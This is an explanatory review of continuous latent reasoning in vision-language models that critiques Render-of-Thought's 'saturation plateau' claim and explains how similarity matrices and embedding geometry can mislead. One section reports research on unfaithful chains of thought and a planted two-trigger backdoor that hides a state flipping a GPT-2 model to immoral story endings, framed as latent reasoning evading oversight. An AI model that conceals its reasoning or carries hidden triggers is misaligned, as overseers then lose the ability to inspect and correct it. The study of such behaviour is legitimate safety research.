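# Can the hidden states of continuous latent reasoning be inspected? Latent visual tokens and the saturation of later positions

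## How a model reasons in hidden vectors

In continuous latent reasoning, a language model feeds vectors of numbers back into itself before it answers, instead of writing its intermediate steps in words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) described an influential version for text, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. From mid-2025, other groups extended the method to models that accept images, and trained the vectors to resemble the numerical codes that such models use for images. People can't read these vectors as they would a sentence, so researchers compare them with one another, train small classifiers on them, or overwrite them and measure the effect on the answer.

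### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector that represents the token and usually contains several hundred to several thousand numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at that position and earlier positions. A layer's output vectors are called its hidden states.

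To produce a word, the model takes the hidden state that the last layer computes at the newest position. A component called the language-model head turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Hao and colleagues,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$, $W$ is the matrix of the head, and softmax rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The decoding program picks one token from this distribution, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. Whatever else $h_t$ contained does not go back in at the bottom of the stack. Later positions can still draw on the intermediate hidden states of earlier ones, but each new pass through the layers begins with a single word.

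A vision-language model adds two parts to a language model. In the standard arrangement, which *Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes, a vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, and a projector maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for word embeddings. The language model then receives patches and words as one sequence of vectors of the same size. Its output is still text, but a hidden state has as many dimensions as an embedded patch, so it can be trained to approximate one.

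### Written reasoning and the case for replacing it

Models usually reason by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in words, before the answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model does more computation than it would if it answered directly. People can read the chain, but it may not be faithful to what the model computed. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) cites studies in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match the computation behind the answer, left information out, or rationalised the answer after the fact.

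Reasoning in words also uses computation inefficiently. Hao and colleagues point out that most tokens in a chain serve fluency while a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each. Their alternative is the latent token, a continuous vector that the model produces at one step and feeds back as its next input without turning it into a word. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to solve school arithmetic problems with six latent tokens. It got 43.7% right, compared with 44.1% for the same model writing out its steps and 19.1% for the same model answering immediately. The loss in accuracy is often larger. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Render-of-Thought*, report that a four-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% on four arithmetic test sets with 32 latent tokens, compared with 79.3% with a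 written chain of about 108 tokens.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a separate argument for pictures in *Machine Mental Imagery*. They give the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where a person pictures how two pieces might fit rather than describing their outlines in words. Their model, Mirage, produces latent visual tokens, which are latent tokens trained to resemble the embedding of an image or part of an image.

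### One latent span, step by step

Suppose that a vision-language model has received a picture and a question. It generates text as usual until it produces a special token that opens a latent span, which is the whole run of latent tokens before the model returns to text. (In Coconut the program inserts this marker itself, directly after the question.) From here on the program skips the language-model head. It takes the last hidden state at the opening marker and hands it to the model as the next input, in the place where a word's embedding would have gone. The model runs this vector through all its layers and computes a new last hidden state, which becomes the following input, and the loop continues for $K$ steps. A second marker closes the span and the model writes its answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the order as

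$$x \to \text{opening marker} \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to \text{closing marker} \to \text{answer},$$

where $x$ is the image and question and each $z_t$ is a latent token. A latent token depends on the image, the question and the latent tokens before it, and never on the answer that follows. Chance plays no part inside the loop. Ordinary generation may draw a word at random from the distribution, but a latent token is simply the hidden state that the network computes, so the same preceding input always yields the same span.

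Some systems adjust the vector before feeding it back into the model. CODI passes it through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step, and Render-of-Thought has a two-layer projection head. Coconut feeds the vector back unchanged.

When the model writes its answer, it can use both the latent tokens and the original image and question, which are still in its context. It may therefore bypass the latent tokens, reaching the answer without relying on their content, and nothing in the architecture prevents this.

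Most of these systems use a fixed number of latent tokens, after which the program inserts the closing marker. Models have proved unreliable at deciding when to stop. Li and colleagues tried ending the span whenever the hidden state came close to a learned "end" vector, and accuracy on V\*, a benchmark for finding small details in images, fell from 81.7% to 39.8%. The model often failed to stop and ran to the maximum length. Hao and colleagues trained a stopping rule for text that worked about as well as a constant length, but they kept the constant length for simplicity. The visual models mostly use between 4 and 16 latent tokens, and Render-of-Thought uses 32 or 64. A model set to 32 latent tokens produces all 32 even if the problem needs fewer steps, which matters when interpreting the later positions.

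A model may also open several latent spans in one answer. *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILVR, a system that alternates between text and spans of eight latent tokens. In a chess puzzle, for instance, it can form a new latent picture at each stage.

### How training shapes the latent tokens

When a model trains on text, each example contains the correct next word, but a latent token has no correct value unless the trainer constructs one. Hao and colleagues don't construct targets for theirs. They start from ordinary chains of thought and replace the written steps with latent tokens, one step at a time, starting with the first. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training changes the latent tokens only to improve the prediction of later words. In CODI, Shen and colleagues also set no targets for individual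 latent tokens. They run the same model twice, once with the written reasoning and once with latent tokens in its place, and train the two runs to have similar hidden states at a single position, the token just before the answer.

The visual models have a target embedding for every latent token, that is, a vector derived from an image which the latent token should match. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, give a general form of the usual loss, which amounts to

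$$\text{loss} = A(z) + \frac{\gamma}{K}\Big[\ell(\hat z_1, z_1^{*}) + \dots + \ell(\hat z_K, z_K^{*})\Big].$$

The first term, $A(z)$, is the next-token prediction loss. It averages $-\log p$ over the words of the correct text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each word given the image, the question, the latent inputs $z$ and the earlier words. It is small when the model assigns the correct words high probability. The second term averages the distance $\ell$ between each latent token $\hat z_k$ that the model produces and its target embedding $z_k^{*}$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. For $\ell$, some groups use the squared difference, which penalises errors in both length and direction. Others use one minus the cosine similarity, which penalises only errors in direction.

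The plain $z$ in the first term stands for whatever the model receives as input at the latent positions during training. Under teacher forcing, $z = z^{*}$, so the model receives the target embeddings and predicts its fifth latent token after four correct ones. In free-running generation, $z = \hat z$, so the model receives its own latent tokens, as it does in use. Free-running training is slower because each latent token can only be computed after the one before it; the method of Hao and colleagues needs $n+1$ passes through the model for $n$ latent tokens. Mirage, ILVR, LVR (the model of Li and colleagues) and a related model called LanteRn all begin with teacher forcing. *Monet* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses free-running training from the start. When the teacher-forced stage ends, a model has not been trained on its own imperfect latent tokens, and in use an error in one of them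 enters the computation of all the later ones.

Most of the visual recipes then add a stage that drops the distance term. Mirage and ILVR continue training on text alone, while the model generates and uses its own latent tokens. LVR and LanteRn move to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers in the right format. The standard algorithm adjusts the probabilities of words, but latent tokens have no probabilities to adjust. For Monet, Wang and colleagues worked around this by treating each latent token as a draw from a bell curve centred on the current model's output, so that a rewarded latent token pulls later ones towards itself. By the end of training, none of these models is still being trained to match its latent tokens to image targets. The term "latent visual token" therefore describes how the vector was first trained, and researchers need to measure whether it still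 resembles an image embedding when the model is used.

### Where the targets come from

The groups differ most in which picture they compute the targets from. Li and colleagues use a region of the input image that annotators marked as relevant to the question. In *LanteRn*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) also start from a marked region but encode it separately. Yang and colleagues make a helper image for each problem, such as a map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. Render-of-Thought uses a picture of the written chain of thought, drawn as a single line of black text on white.

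| Model | Described by | Source of the targets | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Hao and colleagues | None; the loss covers text only | None |
| CODI | Shen and colleagues | None for the latent tokens; the state just before the answer is matched to a run with written reasoning | Absolute difference |
| Mirage | Yang and colleagues | Patch features of a helper image, averaged into a few vectors | Cosine |
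| LVR | Li and colleagues | Embeddings of the input image's patches inside a marked region | Squared |
| Monet | Wang and colleagues | Latent tokens from an earlier training stage with access to auxiliary images | Cosine, at every layer |
| ILVR | Dong and colleagues | Helper-image features most relevant to the current step, chosen by a slowly updated copy of the model | Cosine |
| LanteRn | Viveiros and colleagues | Averaged features of a marked region, encoded separately | Squared |
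| Render-of-Thought | Wang and colleagues | Embeddings of the written reasoning, drawn as an image | Squared |

Findings about one family may not carry over to another, because an image of the written reasoning contains the worked solution, while a crop of the input image contains little that isn't already in the model's input. The models tested are also small by current standards. Hao and colleagues ran Coconut on GPT-2, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both text methods on a model with four billion parameters, and the largest model in the ILVR experiments has eight billion.

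### Reasons to inspect, and three questions to ask

An overseer who reads a chain of thought can watch for deceptive intent or harmful plans. Ramjee argues that latent reasoning prevents this, and trained a GPT-2 model in the Coconut style to show the danger. The model learned two trigger tokens. With the first trigger alone, it gave moral endings to 91.7% of 1,000 test stories, close to the 94.2% it gave with no trigger. With both triggers, it gave immoral endings to 87.6%, although the second trigger alone had almost no effect. The first trigger had changed the model's internal state in a way that was barely visible in its ordinary outputs. The experiment shows that such a state is possible, but Ramjee planted the behaviour deliberately in a very small model, so it remains unknown whether it would arise without being trained in.

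Developers want to inspect hidden vectors so they can trace a model's rationale and find its errors. Wang and colleagues built Render-of-Thought partly because opaque vectors make this hard. When they examined their model's latent tokens, they found that the later ones in a span were nearly identical, a pattern known as saturation.

What such a pattern means depends on the question one asks of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, treat latent reasoning as a causal chain $X \to Z \to Y$, from the input through the latent tokens to the answer. Their experiments address three separate questions:

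- What does a latent token encode? One common test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a frozen hidden state.
- Does it respond to the input? Here the researcher changes the image or the question and checks whether the latent tokens change as well.
- Does the answer depend on it? A replacement test swaps the latent tokens for zeros, noise or another example's tokens, and measures the change in the answer.

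Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A latent token might record an object's position clearly enough for a probe to find it, even if the model takes its answer straight from the image. Latent tokens that hardly vary between inputs might still help by giving the model extra steps of computation. Researchers check for this with dummy tokens, which supply the same number of steps but have no content. On the last question, published results differ by model. Viveiros and colleagues found that four visual models kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one replacement that removed all useful content, while *VideoLVR* (2026) reports interventions in which a video model did benefit from the information in its latent states. A similarity matrix can show that latent tokens vary little across positions or inputs, but not whether the answer would change without them.

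## The saturation reported in Render-of-Thought

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, released Render-of-Thought in January 2026 and presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argued that recent latent-reasoning methods typically train models to reach the right outcome without supervising the intermediate steps, which makes a model's rationale hard to trace. Render-of-Thought gives each step a visible target, a picture of the written solution.

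### Drawing the solution as a single line

One example in Render-of-Thought is an arithmetic problem about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The written solution divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute, then multiplies by 50 to get $10. A program draws this text in 20-pixel type on a strip 32 pixels high and as wide as the text requires. The model's vision encoder then turns the strip into target embeddings. Because the text is on one line, the embeddings follow the order of the words.

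The group first used square images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the text wrapped over several lines. A short solution leaves most of such a square blank, and the blank patches produce embeddings without content, which the model then learns to reproduce. Training on the single line was faster and more stable. Legibility also affected accuracy, which fell from 37.8% to 34.2% on GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged set of school arithmetic problems, when the group halved the height of the strip to 16 pixels.

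### Two stages of training

In stage one, Wang and colleagues freeze the language model and the vision encoder and train only the projection head, the small network that converts a hidden state into a latent token. As usual, the loss adds a prediction loss, here on the closing marker and the answer, to 10 times the average squared distance to the target embeddings.

In stage two they freeze the head and train the language model instead, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. They drop the distance term, so only the prediction loss remains. Stage one lasts for one pass through the training data and stage two for two, so most of the training doesn't use the picture as a target.

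Wang and colleagues argue that the frozen head still constrains the model to hidden states that correspond to meaningful visual representations. This constraint is weak because the head maps any hidden state to a vector, and stage two changes the hidden states. The stage-two loss does not penalise latent tokens that don't resemble images of text.

### Accuracy beside written reasoning

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. The group trained three versions of it: one to answer immediately, one to use latent tokens, and one to write out its reasoning. The latent version used 64 latent tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32 on the other sets.

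| Test set | Immediate answer | Latent tokens | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | 26.2 | 37.8 | 81.2 |
| GSM-Hard | 9.5 | 14.1 | 53.4 |
| SVAMP | 70.0 | 72.7 | 84.3 |
| MultiArith | 85.6 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| MATH | 29.4 | 33.2 | 55.8 |

On MultiArith, the easiest set, the latent tokens provide nearly all the benefit of written reasoning. On GSM8k-Aug they provide about a fifth of it (11.6 points out of 55), and on MATH about a seventh, a gain of roughly 19 of the 500 test problems. The method takes 1.84 seconds per GSM-Hard problem, compared with 8.55 for written reasoning, but on the harder sets the information in the latent tokens is usually far from enough to replace the written solution.

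The group also trained versions that skipped one of the stages. Without stage one, accuracy fell to 24.8% on GSM8k-Aug and 22.2% on MATH, lower than the model that answers immediately. So the alignment with pictures helps, and adding latent steps alone did not. This is only a rough control for the effect of extra computation, because latent tokens from a poorly trained head may do harm that neutral dummy tokens would not. Wang and colleagues credit stage one with preventing "representation collapse", but they support this with accuracy figures and show no similarity matrix for the model trained without it.

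### The plateau

The observation about later positions rests mainly on one MATH problem, which asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Wang and colleagues display the model's 64 latent tokens for this problem in three ways:

- A heatmap colours the numbers inside each latent token by their size, so that similar tokens appear as similar stripes.
- A similarity matrix compares every latent token with every other. A run of similar tokens forms a solid block, with values close to 1.0.
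- A plot of summary statistics follows general properties of the vectors from one position to the next.

All three change over the early positions and then settle. The similarities approach 1.0, the heatmap stripes become nearly identical and the statistics level off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the "core reasoning logic" in the first part of the span and then enters a "saturation plateau". They think the later tokens probably maintain the context the model needs for its answer and add no new steps. The project page repeats this interpretation almost word for word.

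The correct answer is 2220, but the model answered 2200, which is not a multiple of 30. A multiple of 30 must end in 0, and its digits must add up to a multiple of 3, so the number needs at least three 2s. The model's answer meets the first condition but fails the second, which is the harder part of the problem. Wang and colleagues print the wrong answer beside the displays but don't discuss it.

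Their interpretation combines several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Later latent tokens in a span become nearly identical | Visible in the displayed example; no count over a whole test set |
| The early latent tokens contain the core reasoning | None; no probe and no decoding of the tokens |
| The reasoning is complete when the plateau begins | None; the answer in the displayed example is wrong |
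| The later latent tokens hold context for the answer | Indirect at best; the group varied the length of the whole span but did not replace the later tokens alone |
| The answer depends on what the latent tokens contain | Partial; accuracy exceeds that of immediate answers, but there is no replacement test or dummy-token control |

Only the first premise can be checked against the displays. The example gives no evidence that the essential reasoning was done before the plateau. The wrong answer doesn't refute the other premises either, since the model could have finished a faulty line of reasoning and then held its result steady, or encoded the right reasoning and failed to use it when writing the answer.

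How the model ends a span also fits poorly with a clear point of completion. When Wang and colleagues let the model determine when to close the span, accuracy fell to 3.9% on GSM8k-Aug and 2.2% on MATH. They attribute this to hidden states that do not consistently give the closing marker a high probability. If the plateau does mark the end of the reasoning, the model hasn't learned to use it as a signal to stop.

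### The same pattern as a sign of failure

Wang and colleagues include more displays in the paper's appendix, where they interpret similarity differently. For problems from GSM8k-Aug that the model solved, the similarity matrices have a diagonal pattern, in which each latent token resembles its neighbours but differs from tokens further away. They interpret this as a sequential train of thought, with each token distinct enough to carry new information. In two MATH cases, they see blocks along the diagonal, which they say may correspond to stages such as understanding the problem and setting up equations.

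The failures in the appendix come from GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith. Their matrices contain large blocks of highly similar latent tokens, which Wang and colleagues conclude are repetitive and don't advance the reasoning. They therefore interpret high similarity as completed reasoning in the main text but as stalled reasoning in the appendix. The appendix's standard would correctly classify the multiple-of-30 problem as a failure.

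The two interpretations could both be right if something else distinguished a healthy plateau from an unhealthy one. Wang and colleagues mention two candidates, describing the failures as more disordered and higher in variance. Position might be a third, if successful spans converged only near the end. But they set no threshold for any of these, and they don't report how often each pattern accompanies a right or wrong answer. A reader who sees a large block therefore has to know whether the answer was correct before choosing an interpretation.

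The comparison also mixes correctness with the source of the problems. The successes come from the data set the model was trained on, and the failures come from three sets it had not seen. Unfamiliar wording or a different solution length could alter the matrices whether or not the model answers correctly. Written solutions average 127 tokens on GSM8k-Aug, 191 on GSM-Hard and 56 on SVAMP. A fairer test would take many problems from one set, measure the similarity of the later tokens in each span, and compare the results for right and wrong answers.

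In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning*, Li and colleagues also found highly homogeneous latent tokens in other visual models, but further experiments led them to describe the tokens as placeholders that contribute little to the answer. If so, similar tokens need not mean that the reasoning has finished or failed, because it may never have depended on them.

### Is the reasoning "explicit and traceable"?

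In the abstract of the January paper, Wang and colleagues promise to make the latent rationale "explicit and traceable". They kept that phrase in the version published in July, but changed a nearby claim about "competitive performance" to one about the balance of efficiency and accuracy.

The phrase fits the training targets, because anyone can look at the rendered strip and see which letters correspond to a given target embedding. But it does not fit the latent tokens that the model generates, because Render-of-Thought never turns any of them back into text or an image. The vision encoder only converts images to vectors, and the model uses neither the encoder nor the rendering program after training. A reader can inspect only the heatmaps, matrices and statistics, none of which contains a legible step of reasoning.

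In the main example, the rendered strip is a picture of the reference solution from the data set. It ends in 2220, whereas the model answered 2200, so it cannot be a record of how the model reached its answer. This is easy to miss because the layout shows the written solution, then the strip, then the 64 latent tokens, as if each followed from the one before.

Like Render-of-Thought, *ImgCoT* (2026) draws written reasoning as an image, but it trains an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from the latent tokens. Its tokens are discrete, meaning each comes from a fixed list of learned vectors. A person can use the decoder to see what a sequence of latent tokens depicts, though the model may not rely on that picture for its answer. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), which treats Render-of-Thought as its closest visual baseline, also uses a learned list of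 discrete tokens, with the aim of making the reasoning interpretable.

A summary of Tencent Technical Engineering's own article on the method, *Can Rendering Thought Chains as Images Speed Up LLM Reasoning?*, lists "reverse decoding of latent variables" as future work needed to inspect the parts that remain a black box. This describes the method's present state more accurately than the abstract does.

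### How much of the solution fits into the span

Even a perfect decoder might recover only part of a solution, because the latent span may be too short to hold all of it. The strip for the multiple-of-30 problem is 4,309 pixels wide. A preprocessing file on Hugging Face for a sister model lists a patch size of 16 pixels, and the encoder merges patches two by two, so each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. With those settings, the strip would need about 135 visual tokens.

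The model produces 64 latent tokens. If each one corresponds to one visual token, as the stage-one loss implies, they cover 2,048 pixels, or about 48% of the strip. The covered text would end near the words "is also a multiple of 3", before the statement that the number needs three 2s and before the answer. This closely matches the model's mistake, but one example can't show that the missing text caused it.

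For arithmetic problems the limit is 32 latent tokens, or 1,024 pixels of width, which fits about 93 characters at the same average character width. The solution to Weng's problem has around 110 characters, so the covered part would stop near the final calculation, just before the result. Coverage could be even smaller if Render-of-Thought enlarged small images. According to its documentation, Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, which prepares images for a later model in the same family, enlarges any image below 65,536 pixels in total by default. A similar default in Render-of-Thought would spread a short solution over more patches, so 32 latent tokens would cover less of it. The longer strip in the MATH example is above that threshold and would not be enlarged.

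These figures depend on the encoder's standard settings and on there being one latent token per patch. Wang and colleagues do not describe a step that condenses a long strip into 32 or 64 embeddings. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) identifies a general mismatch of this kind in methods that train latent tokens to reproduce a visual target. These methods use many latent tokens in training but only a small, fixed number when the model answers.

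Render-of-Thought reports "3-4×" compression, but most of that reduction comes from stopping at 32 or 64 tokens. A visual token covers about three characters at this type size, roughly as many as an ordinary text token, so drawing the words saves few tokens or none. Allowing enough latent tokens to cover more of the text did not improve accuracy, so a longer span is not an easy remedy.

The limited coverage is a problem for the idea that the plateau begins once the reasoning is finished. A span that followed the rendered line would still be in the middle of the solution at its sixty-fourth token, so its latent tokens should keep changing as the words change. If they become nearly identical before then, they have probably stopped following the line. Stage two could have caused this, since it no longer rewards a match with the picture, or the projection head may never have learned to follow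 the line that far. Alternatively, the encoder may give very similar embeddings to all stretches of black text on white, in which case the targets themselves would produce a block in the similarity matrix. Wang and colleagues don't show one for the targets. Outside researchers could make one and compare it with the generated tokens position by position, because TencentBAC's *RoT* collection on Hugging Face includes trained models with two and four billion parameters.

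## What similarity matrices, heatmaps and embedding statistics measure

A solid block in a similarity matrix, identical stripes in a heatmap and a flat line of summary statistics all come from the same vectors, so they are not independent signs that a model has stopped changing its latent tokens. Each display also discards most of what the vectors contain. A latent token in the seven-billion-parameter LVR model has 3,584 numbers, but a similarity matrix reduces a pair of tokens to a single value, and a plot of norms reduces each token to its length. Very different spans of latent tokens can therefore produce the same picture.

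### The similarity matrix

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ numbers each,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\lVert u\rVert$, the norm, is the length of $u$: the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a span of $K$ latent tokens, the matrix has $K$ rows and $K$ columns, and the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the cosine between tokens $i$ and $j$. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each token with itself.

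In a similarity heatmap, saturation appears as a bright square in the corner where the later positions meet, while a span that keeps changing gives only a bright band along the diagonal. The adjacent cosine, a common summary, can't distinguish these cases because it averages only over neighbouring pairs. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, by Xiao and colleagues, reports an adjacent cosine of 0.94 for one LVR span of 126 latent tokens, but an average of 0.73 over all pairs. A cosine of 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees, and a span that turned that far in the same plane at every step would be perpendicular to its starting direction within five steps.

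High values across the whole matrix can also mislead. Suppose that each latent token is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. When we multiply two such tokens, only the shared parts contribute, giving $10 \times 10 = 100$. Each token has length $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{101}$. So

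$$\cos = \frac{100}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99.$$

The matrix is bright everywhere, although the individual parts have nothing in common. The cosine would be 0.90 if the shared part had length 3, and 0.50 if it had length 1. In this example, the cosine depends only on the length of the shared part relative to the individual parts. The shared part could be the topic of the question, or a constant offset present in every vector the model computes. A later layer may still extract the individual parts easily.

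Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on vector length. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) illustrates this with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. Multiplying the second by five leaves the cosine unchanged. This is useful if only the pattern of numbers matters, but it loses information if length encodes something such as confidence. If the tokens in a span kept one direction but doubled in length at every step, the heatmap would show a uniform block with every cosine equal to 1.

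### Uneven embedding spaces

Researchers found these problems in ordinary language models years before latent visual tokens existed. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, their average cosine similarity would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, so even unrelated words had almost the same direction there. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. This uneven use of directions is called anisotropy.

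Coconut's latent tokens in GPT-2 come from that last layer. Unless Coconut training changed the model's geometry, a similarity matrix of those tokens would show high similarity regardless of their role in the reasoning.

A cosine therefore has to be compared with a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If the average between random words is 0, the word's vector hardly changes with context. If that average is 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words are. Ethayarajh estimated a baseline for each layer from 1,000 random words and subtracted it from the measured similarity.

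Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the narrow cone to a few dimensions, which they called "rogue dimensions". Cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_iv_i / (\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, a model from 2019, a single dimension contributed more than 99%.

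Rogue dimensions also affect which pairs look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one from BERT's second-to-last layer and recomputed all the cosines, and the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. They then set individual dimensions to zero and found that those that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly large effect on the model's word predictions. So a similarity matrix may mostly reflect a few dimensions that lack a comparable influence on what the model does.

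*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raised a different objection, that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary scaling of the coordinates. The paper studied linear recommender models, which score an item for a user by taking the dot product of their vectors. Under one training objective, stretching a dimension of the item vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the user vectors by the same factor leaves every score unchanged. For instance, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first dimension threefold gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8, yet the model makes the same recommendations. Under another objective, the scaling is fixed and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues proved these results for linear models and expect similar or larger problems in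 deep networks, but did not demonstrate them.

The replies from 2026 differ on how widely the objection applies. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the result but limits it to embeddings that were not normalised to a common length in training. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends it, arguing that any invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines. It therefore recommends that researchers prefer quantities that such transformations do not change.

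Mirage, Monet and ILVR train latent visual tokens with a cosine loss, so cosine similarity is a suitable way to compare a latent token with its target. However, that loss does not set the angle between two tokens of the same span. All the tokens within one trained model still share the same coordinates, so comparing two cosines from that model is safer than interpreting either value alone.

### Subtracting the mean and equalising the variance

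Centring means subtracting an average vector from every token before taking the cosine. In the worked example, subtracting the average over the span removes the shared part of length 10. This leaves each token with its individual part minus the average individual part, and the cosine between any two of these remainders is $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.14 for eight tokens. Outside the diagonal, the matrix changes from uniformly bright to nearly blank.

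Subtracting a span's mean from each of its vectors reveals differences of any size, including rounding errors. The resulting similarity matrix would be the same if the remainders had length 0.001 instead of 1, so it can't show whether the differences are large enough to matter. A careful report would also give the length of the remainders relative to the original vectors.

The result also depends on which average is subtracted. Subtracting an average over many different inputs removes only what all of them have in common, so it tests whether a constant offset explains the similarity. If one question's tokens share a part that other questions' tokens lack, that part remains and the block stays bright. Subtracting the span's own average removes that part too, and so tests whether positions differ from one another.

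Even after centring, a direction along which the vectors vary much more than along others can dominate cosine similarity. For example, the centred vectors (20, 1, 1) and (20, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.99. If the first dimension has a standard deviation of 20 across the data set and the other two have a standard deviation of 1, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), which have a cosine of −0.33. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend this step, called standardisation, and found that it brought cosine similarity closer to people's judgments of which words are alike.

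Whitening goes further by rotating the vectors to their principal directions (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, next most and so on) and then giving every direction the same variance. This also handles dominant directions that mix several dimensions. If the variances come from the same set of vectors, whitened cosines stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, which answers the objection about coordinates. But a direction with a millionth of the variance then counts as much as one with half of it, so whitening can amplify noise, especially when there are few vectors or they lie mostly along a small number of directions.

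### Latent tokens beside dummy tokens and ordinary text

Xiao and colleagues applied these corrections to the LVR model on 697 questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks such as counting, jigsaws and judging depth. They computed the adjacent cosine for the model's latent tokens and, for comparison, for dummy tokens placed after the same image and question and for the tokens of an ordinary text continuation.

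| Adjacent cosine | Latent tokens | Dummy tokens | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.482 |
| Centred | 0.817 | 0.998 | 0.521 |
| Whitened | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.095 |

Ordinary text provides the baseline that Ethayarajh's work shows is needed. If the narrow cone accounted for all the similarity between latent tokens, the hidden states of neighbouring words would have a similarly high cosine. Their cosine is only 0.48, so the latent tokens are more alike than the model's usual hidden states.

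The dummy tokens are a control for content, and their adjacent cosine of 0.99 is higher than that of the latent tokens. A high adjacent cosine can therefore arise without any reasoning in the tokens, so it isn't evidence that reasoning has taken place or finished. This is plausibly because neighbouring dummy tokens have nearly the same input and context, whereas neighbouring words differ in both. The comparison doesn't show that latent tokens function as dummy tokens, since they might hold content in the part that varies.

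Centring lowers the cosine between neighbouring latent tokens only from 0.89 to 0.82, so a constant offset explains little of their similarity. The dummy tokens' cosine rises slightly, which shows that the mean was taken over a wider set than each dummy sequence, because sixteen vectors centred on their own mean sum to zero, and that is impossible if every neighbouring pair points in almost the same direction. The centred figures therefore leave open whether the latent tokens for each question share a component specific to that question.

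Whitening, the strictest correction, has a larger effect. It lowers the cosine for ordinary text from 0.52 to 0.10, so a few high-variance directions accounted for most of the similarity between neighbouring words, much as Timkey and van Schijndel found in older models. Such directions can't explain most of the similarity between latent tokens, whose cosine is still 0.61 after whitening. That is far higher than the cosine for words and only slightly below the 0.65 for dummy tokens.

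Xiao and colleagues also report a residualised cosine, for the latent tokens alone. Residualising removes the part of each vector that other variables predict, in this case presumably the context. The cosine between adjacent tokens is still 0.78 afterwards, so if they did remove the context, it can't account for most of the similarity between neighbours.

These figures are all averages over whole spans. They show that neighbouring latent tokens are alike on average, but not that they become more alike later in the span, which is what saturation means.

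### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows the values in the hidden states directly, unlike a similarity matrix. It usually has one row per position and one column per dimension. The colour scale affects how visible a change in those values is.

Plotting programs often fit the colour scale to the smallest and largest values in each panel. A span with values between −1 and 1 then looks identical to one with the same pattern between −0.01 and 0.01. On a shared scale, the weaker span would look blank. Xiao and colleagues scale the colours separately for each example in their maps of which image regions influence an answer, so they compare models only by where the influence falls, not by how strong it is.

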